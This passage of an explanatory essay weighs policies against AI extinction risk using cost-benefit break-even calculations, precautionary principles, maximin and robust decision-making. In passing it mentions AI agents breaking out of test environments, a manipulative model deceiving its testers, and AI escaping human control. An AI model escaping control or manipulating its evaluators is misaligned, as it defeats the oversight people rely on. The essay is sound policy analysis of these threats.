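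### How much the policy changes the risk

The 3 in a million is how much the programme must lower the probability of catastrophe, not the probability itself. The table shows three imaginary cases.

| Chance of catastrophe without the programme | Chance with it | Reduction | Value of the reduction | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | $0 | No |
| 10% | 9.9999% | 1 in a million | $3.4 billion | No |
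| 0.1% | 0.099% | 10 in a million | $34 billion | Yes |

A legislator who thinks the danger is 10% can therefore reasonably vote against a programme, and one who thinks it is 0.1% can reasonably vote for it. Officials often know even less about how much a programme would reduce the risk than about the risk itself. Forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction, but very few of how much a particular law would change that chance. The law's effect depends on whether companies would obey it, what they would have done without it, and whether the failure it prevents is the one that would have killed people.

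A policy can also raise the risk. If the United States paused alone, a less careful developer might take the lead, and research meant to make AI safer might also make it more useful and so speed up its development. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 in a million

The programme will probably help, but it no longer breaks even, because that would require a 65% chance of helping. Enormous stakes don't strengthen the case for action here, because they multiply the harm from a bad policy as well as the benefit from a good one. If a policy is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake.

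### Published estimates

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade. They propose spending up to $400 billion over ten years on measures such as vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They assume this would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points.

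0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives  
181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion  
$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

These choices are cautious because they assume a low value of life, a high discount rate and a benefit that arrives entirely at the end of the decade. With the figures Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

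The result depends on the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for which the paper offers little evidence. The paper claims that, across a huge number of imagined worlds like ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious figures, the programme would not justify its cost if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

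Most of the money would also go on pandemics, where the evidence is better. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. That estimate doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, but there is no similar record of past disasters to justify that spending. On the cautious figures, the $10 billion would have to lower the risk by about 15 in a million to be worth spending.

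Shulman and Thornley count only present-day Americans because they think the usual argument for preventing extinction would justify too much sacrifice. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. A government that accepted this would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley expect a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve most of the reduction anyway, because the best measures already pass that test and later ones would partly duplicate them. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Citizens who care about future generations could still pay extra. At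 $5 each per year, Americans would raise $1.65 billion annually, which might pay for refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers only the risk from AI. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction in about ten years, which spending a year's GDP would lower to 0.75% and no amount of spending could lower below 0.5%. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it.

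The 15.8% figure fails the simple break-even test. At the paper's GDP of $85,000 per person, it would cost each American about $134,000 over the decade, but reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's income to remove all of the removable risk, yet in the model they pay 158% to remove two-thirds of it. The model seems to compare a one-time payment with an annual cost. With the other assumptions unchanged, even the first dollar would break even only if the risk were about 2.5%. The recommended shares of GDP are therefore probably much too high, though Jones is right that the answer depends on the size of the risk and how effectively money reduces it.

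In earlier work, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose people expect to live another 40 years, and AI has a 5% chance of killing them all now but otherwise cures enough diseases to give them 50. Their remaining life expectancy rises to 47.5 years (0.95 × 50), so a person who cared only about living longer would accept the gamble. But this compares risky AI now only with no AI ever. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends the model by adding the option of pausing to work on safety and allowing the economy to grow without AI. The second change weakens the case for accepting high risks.

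### The rules for American agencies

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's guide to cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version lets an agency present several scenarios without probabilities when the science is too uncertain. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, complains that the circular does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. He suggests weighting the best and worst plausible outcomes according to how pessimistic the decision-maker is, whereas the maximin rule considers only the worst.

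*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes requiring agencies to estimate probabilities even for extreme risks, and also to justify their rules in words without relying on those estimates. This is a sensible safeguard, because an official can defend a rule on laboratory leaks or model security without knowing whether it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million or 20 in a million.

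OMB revised the circular in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new version dropped the default assumption that society is neutral about risk. Someone neutral about risk is indifferent between losing $1 for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. Most people would pay more than $1 to avoid the gamble, as they do when they buy insurance. OMB also lowered the default discount rate to 2%, from the 3% and 7% agencies had used, and told agencies to look far enough into the future to include all of a rule's important effects. The draft had included a footnote encouraging agencies to consider whether catastrophic risks would impose costs on future generations. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote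 and asked for further changes, including a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms.

OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*), and the 2003 version is back in force. That April, OMB's director also restored the 1992 text of the companion guide for federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

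The change matters less for superintelligence than for slower dangers. Saving a life valued at $10 million ten years from now is worth $8.2 million today at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 million at 7%. Saving one in a century is worth $1.4 million at 2% but only about $11,500 at 7%. An official who expects the danger within a decade can therefore make nearly the same case under either version. The circular also covers only regulations that agencies write, so a treaty or an act of Congress banning superintelligence would not have to pass its test.

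### When tiny probabilities take over

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should live as if God exists. They would give up something finite for a possible infinite reward, so any probability above zero is enough. One reply is that a different god might punish people for living this way, and an equally small probability of that would support the opposite conclusion.

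Pascal's mugging is a puzzle that arises even when the promised reward is finite. An unarmed stranger asks a man for the $100 in his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something worth $1,000. The man puts the chance at one in a trillion, so he refuses. The stranger then promises something worth $1,000 trillion. At the same odds, the expected value of handing over the wallet is now $1,000, and if the man lowers his probability, the stranger can raise the offer again. Critics of spending to prevent extinction suspect its supporters of raising the number of lives at stake in the same way.

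Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for letting a tiny chance of a vast outcome outweigh the near certainty of an ordinary one. A fanatical government would cancel a clean-air programme that was almost certain to save thousands of people, and spend the money on a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject consistently. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. Reducing that chance by another 0.001% of its value while enormously multiplying the number of lives seems better still. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million, although every step looked like an improvement. Anyone who refuses the last gamble has to pick a step where a vast gain was not worth such a tiny loss of probability.

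The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in research on climate change. Extremes are very rare in many things, such as people's heights, but much more common in things with "fat tails". Phillips-Robins gives the example of American share prices, which once rose by 50.3% in a month. If they varied the way heights do, the largest monthly rise in 150 years would have been about 16%.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain assumptions, fat tails make the expected loss infinite. Economists usually assume that each further loss hurts more than the one before. In one common version, each time people lose half of what they have left to live on, the harm doubles. Suppose there is a ½ chance that they lose half once, a ¼ chance that it happens twice, a ⅛ chance that it happens three times, and so on:

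½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum never stops growing, so people should give up nearly everything to reduce the danger. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be 1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). Fat tails arise when people have little evidence about how widely outcomes can vary, because a few observations can't rule out that extreme outcomes are more likely than they seem.

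The harm can't really be infinite, since people accept some risk of death in return for money or convenience. An official could stop the sum at a worst possible outcome, such as extinction. But the total depends on where the official stops, since it is 10 after ten halvings and 20 after twenty. The break-even calculation avoids this problem by stopping at the death of every American. The problem returns if the official also counts fates worse than death, or an unlimited number of future generations.

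### The repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to do. But a government that ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore a thousand separate dangers that each had a one in two million chance of happening, even though the chance that at least one of them would happen is about one in 2,000. Drivers who followed the same rule would never wear a seat belt, because the chance of needing it on any one trip is far below one in a million.

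Another repair is to cap the value of what is at stake, so that the mugger's larger promises eventually add nothing. The result depends on where the cap is set. The judge Richard Posner gave $600 trillion as a minimum cost of extinction. With that figure, the $10 billion programme must lower the risk by 17 in a million, instead of 3, to justify its cost. Near the cap, an official would also have to be almost indifferent between saving one billion people and two billion, which is hard to defend.

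Phillips-Robins favours giving less weight to estimates with little support. Suppose past programmes have returned about $2 for every dollar spent, with a typical variation of $1. An advocate claims that a new programme will return $10, but the estimate could easily be wrong by $10. A standard formula weights the claim and the past record by how precise each is:

2 + (10 − 2) × 1² ÷ (1² + 10²) ≈ $2.08

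If the advocate claims $1,000 and could easily be wrong by $1,000, the same formula gives $2.001. The bigger promise is therefore worth less, which is the right result when the promise comes from a mugger.

This is the most attractive of the repairs, but it works badly when something really is unprecedented. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new type might destroy a whole port. An official who judged that claim by the record of earlier bombs would have found it absurd and ignored the letter. The method also needs a reference class of past programmes, and people disagree about which one fits AI.

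### Does the Pascal charge fit AI?

Most published estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too high for a Pascal's mugging, which relies on a minuscule chance of an enormous loss. They range from well under 1% to tens of percent. An American's chance of dying in a road accident over a decade is about 0.1%, and road-safety policy is not usually dismissed as a Pascal's mugging.

A sceptic may think all these estimates are far too high. If she puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion, removing the danger completely would be worth $3.4 million to Americans, and she should reject the $10 billion programme. The mugging depends on promises that can grow faster than the victim's doubts, but here the loss is limited because the number of living Americans is fixed. The problem returns if supporters of the programme also count future generations. A trillion future people, valued at $10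 million each, are worth $10 million trillion, so lowering the risk by one in a billion would justify the programme's cost.

The charge fits better when it concerns the effect of a policy. A legislator can believe that the danger is 10% and still suspect that someone invented the 3-in-a-million reduction to make a favourite programme pass. Most safety measures make only a small difference to any one person, so a small effect is not suspicious in itself. But the advocate needs to explain how the programme would prevent a disaster and why it is more likely to help than to backfire.

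The size of the risk matters much more when the policy is expensive. The $10 billion programme would justify its cost by removing less than a thousandth of the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. If a worldwide halt cost the United States 5% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $14.5 trillion, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, counting only American lives. On these figures, an official who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should reject the halt even if it would eliminate the risk. One who accepts the AI experts' 3% should support it if it would remove about a seventh of the risk.

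## When does the precautionary principle apply?

Officials can use break-even analysis to work out how far a policy must lower the risk, but this is little help if they have no idea how large the risk is. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for that situation. All of them are versions of "better safe than sorry", but they differ so much that two legislators could both support the principle and vote in opposite ways on a bill to ban superintelligence.

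The principle became popular because regulators had often waited too long to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Officials disregarded the danger until scientists proved a link with lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige a government to act. A legislature that applied the same rule to AI could still decline to regulate AI companies because a law would cost too much or would not work. *On the Limits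 of the Precautionary Principle* contrasts the Rio wording with a stronger formulation by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people must take precautions or give up the activity, even if the precautions are not cost-effective.

The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle is the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at a conference in 1998. It has no legal force. According to the statement, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some of the causal links are unproven. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, not on the public.

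The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between these two. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified the possible harm and obtained as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and only if the risk is still uncertain. Any measure they adopt must be proportionate to the level of protection they want, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with measures they have already taken in similar areas. They must also compare the advantages and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

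Under the proportionality test, officials should not aim for zero risk and should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. A total ban may go too far, though the Commission accepts that it is sometimes the only possible response. Officials can also respond by funding research, informing the public or deciding to do nothing. They must consider the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible, which matters for AI because experts disagree widely.

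The review test would pose a problem for a worldwide halt. Precautionary measures have no fixed end date and last until the science improves, but a halt on large training runs would stop some experiments that could show whether large models are safe. Researchers could still study smaller models. If their results didn't carry over to larger ones, a provisional halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

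European law already requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to show that the product is dangerous. Officials can shift this burden of proof to companies case by case, but the Commission says this cannot become a general rule.

Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof for advanced AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that people who want to build AI as generally intelligent as humans should have to demonstrate that the risks are manageable, and that this is not the same as a ban. Häggström also thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. A drug company can test a pill on a few hundred volunteers before selling it, but Häggström explains why AI companies can't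 do the equivalent. No finite set of tests covers everything a model may encounter in use, and the company has to run the model to test it, so a model that was very good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers. If nobody can meet a burden of proof, imposing it amounts to a ban. A legislator who wants to avoid a ban would have to say what evidence would be enough.

### Three parts of a precautionary rule

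In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel breaks every version of the principle down into a threshold of harm, a threshold of evidence and a required response. The last row of the table shows the version he prefers.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
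| European Commission | Effects on health or the environment that exceed the level society accepts | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, reviewed as the science develops |
| Wingspread statement | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Steel | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible way for the activity to cause it | Phase the activity out or restrict it significantly |

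Changing any part of the precautionary principle can change what it implies for AI. A version that requires a ban whenever irreversible harm is possible would force governments to ban advanced AI and many other things. Few people would object to a version that, given the same possibility, required only that companies report accidents. People who argue about whether "the" precautionary principle applies to AI may therefore agree about the danger but have different responses in mind.

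### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one way to make the principle precise. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two options:

| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | You receive $100 | Somebody shoots you |
| B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

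Maximin selects B because B's worst outcome, a slap on the wrist, is better than A's, a bullet. That choice looks obvious when nobody knows the odds. But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, points out that A might be better if it were 99.99999% likely to pay the $100 and B were equally likely to end in the slap. Maximin would still select B, even if A paid a million dollars.

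Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could end in an outcome that they can't accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

Scher and colleagues' proposal to halt large training runs worldwide is a good test case. It probably satisfies the first condition, because forecasters' estimates of the danger differ widely.

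The case for a halt may not meet the third condition, even though hardly any outcome is less acceptable than extinction. Rawls assumed that the cautious choice guarantees a tolerable minimum, and a halt doesn't, because a secret project might build superintelligence anyway. Extinction is then the worst case with or without a halt, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Supporters of a halt can reply that it makes extinction much less likely. That is a good argument, but it relies on comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to do without.

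The second condition is harder to satisfy. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Passengers can easily give up five minutes, but Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than that. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and money.

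One way to defend the second condition is to say that no gain could make up for extinction. Jonathan Aldred has interpreted the condition similarly, as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. But although few people would accept certain death for any sum of money, most accept a small risk of death to drive across town for dinner.

A better defence is that a halt might only postpone the gains. If AI would cure a disease in 2035, a ten-year halt moves the cure to 2045. People who catch the disease in 2050 would still be cured, but those who die of it in 2040 could have been saved without the halt. The loss also depends on where governments set the limit. Scher and colleagues would set it below the scale of some models already in use, and a limit above all existing models would give up less.

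The other contested condition is that the threat must be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a threat's plausibility by scientific criteria such as coherence, precedent and analogy, and allows that a plausible threat may still be very improbable. An AI agent escaping its makers' control is realistic by that standard, because agents have already broken out of test environments. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence killing everyone is realistic, because that depends on the assumptions about goals and control that researchers can test only late. Bareis and colleagues regard such futures as speculative.

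The second and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together. An official who expects AI to plateau soon will think that a halt gives up little, but will also find the threat unrealistic. One who expects superintelligence will take the threat seriously, but will also see enormous possible gains. Both conditions hold only for someone who thinks that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone and would bring few benefits if built now. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view, since they think that a superintelligence built with current techniques would leave nobody alive to enjoy the benefits. But anyone that confident of disaster doesn't need a rule meant for people who can't assign probabilities.

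### Sunstein's defence of maximin

Sunstein discusses four objections to maximin. The first is that Gardiner's conditions make maximin trivial. If people could remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they would pay without needing a principle. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely like this. Gardiner thought that climate change satisfied the conditions because the costs of stabilising emissions were manageable, but Sunstein expects that a government following maximin would cause much higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. Steel adds that many rules lead to the same choice in easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow when precaution is expensive.

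The second objection is that only an infinitely cautious person would use maximin. Suppose one option brings great wealth with a probability of 99.9999% and a terrible outcome otherwise. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome is slightly better, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that maximin is for people who don't know the probabilities, and the example supplies them. He concedes that the objection has some force when people know the range in which a probability falls. If officials knew only that the chance of a catastrophe was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still tell them to eliminate that chance, almost regardless of what they had to give up.

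The third objection, which many economists make to Knight, is that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to outcomes. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers reveal probabilities too, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

The fourth objection, which Sunstein considers the strongest, is that true Knightian uncertainty is rare, because officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. He accepts this but thinks that there are exceptions and that we are living with some of them. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

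Supporters of precaution can make their case even if catastrophe is unlikely. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people can reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. A cautious official might, for example, treat a 1% chance of catastrophe as if it were 2%. That would justify more spending on prevention, but not unlimited spending.

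Sunstein decides by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He imagines one option with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another with a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, one would choose the first, giving up a possible 5 extra points to avoid possibly losing 1 more. This is sensible if that 1 point is a matter of life and death, but foolish if it is a minor inconvenience.

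Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the formula for his weighting of best and worst outcomes, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the official's pessimism:

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

When α, the weight on the worst outcome, is 0.5, Sunstein's first option scores 2.5 and his second scores 4.5. When α is 0.9, they score −3.5 and −3.9. The first option, which is the more cautious one, scores higher only if α is above about 0.83. Maximin is the extreme case in which α is 1.

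For AI, the formula's result depends heavily on whether a halt would work. Suppose that unrestricted AI would at best be worth $1 quadrillion to Americans and at worst would kill them all, a loss of $3.4 quadrillion at $10 million per life. If a halt is safe and worth nothing in both the best and worst cases, the formula favors it whenever α is above about 0.23, so even a fairly optimistic official should choose it. But if a secret project could still cause extinction during the halt, the worst cases are equal and the formula favors unrestricted AI at every α below 1. The formula is too crude to settle the question, since it ignores whether a halt makes the worst case less likely. To account for that, officials would need at least a rough comparison of probabilities.

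Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when their possible gains are not hugely different, and when playing safe doesn't cause extreme losses. In harder cases he leaves the decision to judgement. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He includes AI among his examples. A permanent ban on advanced AI does poorly by his criteria because of the gains it would give up. Strict security and testing requirements do better because they would give up much less, though they might not prevent the worst case.

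### Does precaution forbid every option?

In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein argues that the strongest versions of the principle are incoherent because any policy would violate them. If governments must prevent every possible harm, they must restrict AI because it could kill everyone. But they must also leave it unrestricted, because patients could die without a treatment that AI would have found, or a less careful developer could take the lead.

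The obvious reply is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats with some evidence behind them. Steel thinks this is not enough, because the harm from a precaution may meet the same conditions. He also rejects the suggestion that officials should consider only the danger they are trying to prevent. Doctors give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, but it would be unreasonable to ignore the resistant bacteria that overuse produces. Arguing that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it doesn't help either, because passing a regulation is also an action that can cause harm.

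Steel's own solution has two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. In his example, climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. The warming counts as a catastrophe and the tax does not, so the principle recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

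If the United States alone paused AI development, a less careful developer elsewhere could plausibly cause the same catastrophe, so Steel's preferred version of the principle would forbid the pause as well as unrestricted development. A worldwide halt avoids that problem only if governments can enforce it, and trying to enforce it could lead to a conflict between nuclear powers. Requiring companies to secure their models against theft would not obviously lead to catastrophe, so the principle easily permits it. Steel's approach answers the objection that the principle forbids every option, but it favours modest measures, which might be too weak if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

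In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson complains that Steel never defines "catastrophe" or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a serious gap for AI. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives a year. Ten million deaths would presumably count as a catastrophe, so the halt would fail the consistency test. The halt could pass if an official set the threshold of harm at extinction, which delayed treatments would not cause. That might be the right threshold, but choosing it only because it allows the halt would be suspicious.

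The philosopher Martin Peterson offers a proof that formal versions of the principle conflict with standard rules of rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* reports that some philosophers find the proof convincing, while others think it makes overly restrictive assumptions about uncertainty and preference. The proof assumes, among other things, that people can list every outcome and say which are more likely, and they can do neither for superintelligence.

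### Modified crops and nuclear power

Genetically modified crops and nuclear power used to be standard examples of when to be cautious. Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that the crops met his conditions. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people choosing whether to use nuclear power should act as if the worst were bound to happen. Sunstein now calls both examples "badly out of date".

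The main drawback of precaution with modified crops is that less food is grown. Sunstein notes that strict regulation could deprive very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. In 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field trials of an aubergine engineered to resist insects. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, call this the first time any court had treated the precautionary principle as a decisive reason to act against modified crops. Scientists in the Philippines and the United States called the decision anti-science, while others strongly defended it. The court reversed the ruling the following year because the trials had already finished.

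Manson uses the same crops to show how caution can accumulate unnoticed. Scientists following Steel's approach would demand more evidence before they called a crop safe. Regulators whom the government had told to favour precaution would then choose a precautionary rule for judging the scientists' report. The same possible harm would count two or three times. Something similar could happen with AI if testers reported the worst plausible result, a regulator added a safety margin, and a legislature then set the legal limit lower still.

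In his argument about nuclear power, Elster assumed that the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. That assumption is hard to defend when the alternative is coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that the main question in energy policy is now which choice is the precautionary one, rather than whether to apply the precautionary principle. People who worry about AI also disagree about which choice is the cautious one. Some think it is a halt, while others think it is keeping the most safety-conscious company in the lead.

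There are also many cases of too little precaution. The European Environment Agency has collected examples in which governments received early warnings and usually acted late, including asbestos, benzene, lead in petrol and mad cow disease. Steel concludes from the historical record that excessive precaution has been much rarer. He may be right, but the harm from excessive precaution is harder to count than lung disease caused by asbestos, because nobody knows how many people a forbidden technology would have saved. Humanity also survived every mistake on both lists, so the record is little help in deciding how to weigh a mistake that could kill everyone.

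### What counts as one decision?

A rule with a threshold can also give opposite answers depending on whether officials assess decisions one at a time or as a series. The philosopher Vredenburgh raises this problem in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's work on how humanity might survive AI. Suppose that a precautionary rule applies to any decision with at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that each new AI model adds 0.05%. A regulator who assesses the models one at a time will approve them all, even though the total risk reaches about 1% after twenty models and nearly 5% after a hundred. Vredenburgh notes that the principle may even support releasing a single model, because the benefit is significant and the added risk is tiny. If the regulator assesses the whole series as one decision, the principle supports caution.

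Häggström makes a related point about the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. But if each company treated 2% as acceptable for each release, the risks would soon add up:

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

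If each model release carried a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over those 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be about 0.06%. These figures assume that the releases are independent and equally dangerous. Companies might learn from early releases and make later ones safer, although the later models would also be more capable.

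In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) argues that precautionary principles can prevent procrastination only if they govern a series of choices over time, and that even then they are easy to evade. The threshold for precaution is usually vague, so approving one more model never seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore risks they have already run. A regulator who has approved nineteen models without disaster may assess the twentieth, and each one after it, without counting the earlier risks.

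Ignoring past risks is sometimes correct. A driver who has jumped a drawbridge safely is no longer in danger from that jump. But if each release makes power grids and banks a little more dependent on fragile AI systems, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, the danger from earlier releases remains. A regulator would need to know whether each model adds temporary or lasting risk, and a model whose weights anyone can download may add both.

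A legislature could cap the total risk for a decade and divide it among the companies, but nobody can measure a 0.05% chance of extinction well enough to enforce the cap. The limit on computation proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers the whole series of models, so nobody has to identify the one that is too dangerous. They argue that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. But such a limit also stops harmless models.

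Companies benefit if regulators assess one model at a time, while campaigners for a ban benefit if regulators assess the whole race. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the broader scope, given how they have handled climate change. Politicians would at least find it easier to choose fairly if they wrote the scope into law before any company had a finished model waiting for approval.

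## Which policies hold up whichever assumptions prove true?

Two legislators who disagree about whether superintelligence is a realistic threat can still vote for the same bill if it would do reasonably well whichever of them is right. Such a bill is a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Similarly, a light raincoat is a robust choice for a week in Scotland when the forecast is unknown. It is adequate in most weather, though a T-shirt would be better in the sun and heavy waterproofs would be better in a storm.

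### Planning without a forecast

In most policy analysis, experts predict what will happen, and officials choose the policy that would work best if the prediction came true. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this approach "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. It works well when predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

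Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, starts with the policies and looks for the futures that would break them:

1. Officials and other interested people list their goals, the options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They work out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
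4. They show officials the trade-offs between the options, or revise an option to fix its weakness and test it again.

Lempert and colleagues describe an example from the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures, and it failed in nearly 120 of them, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. The failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, and agreed to update the plan if supply fell too far behind demand. The revised plan failed in only 25 futures, and even customers who doubted climate change could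 support it.

The method can also expose an assumption that nobody has examined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress guaranteed part of the cost of terrorism insurance. Before Congress renewed the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, which many people found unrealistic. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of model runs and found that the guarantee would probably save taxpayers money if Congress paid the uninsured almost any amount.

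Superintelligence is a harder case, because nobody can model it as well as they can model rainfall and groundwater. Officials can use Robust Decision Making without knowing which assumptions are true, but they need a model that gets the consequences of each assumption roughly right. An official who assumes that AI will escape human control still needs to know how much a monitoring law would help in that case.

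### A worked example

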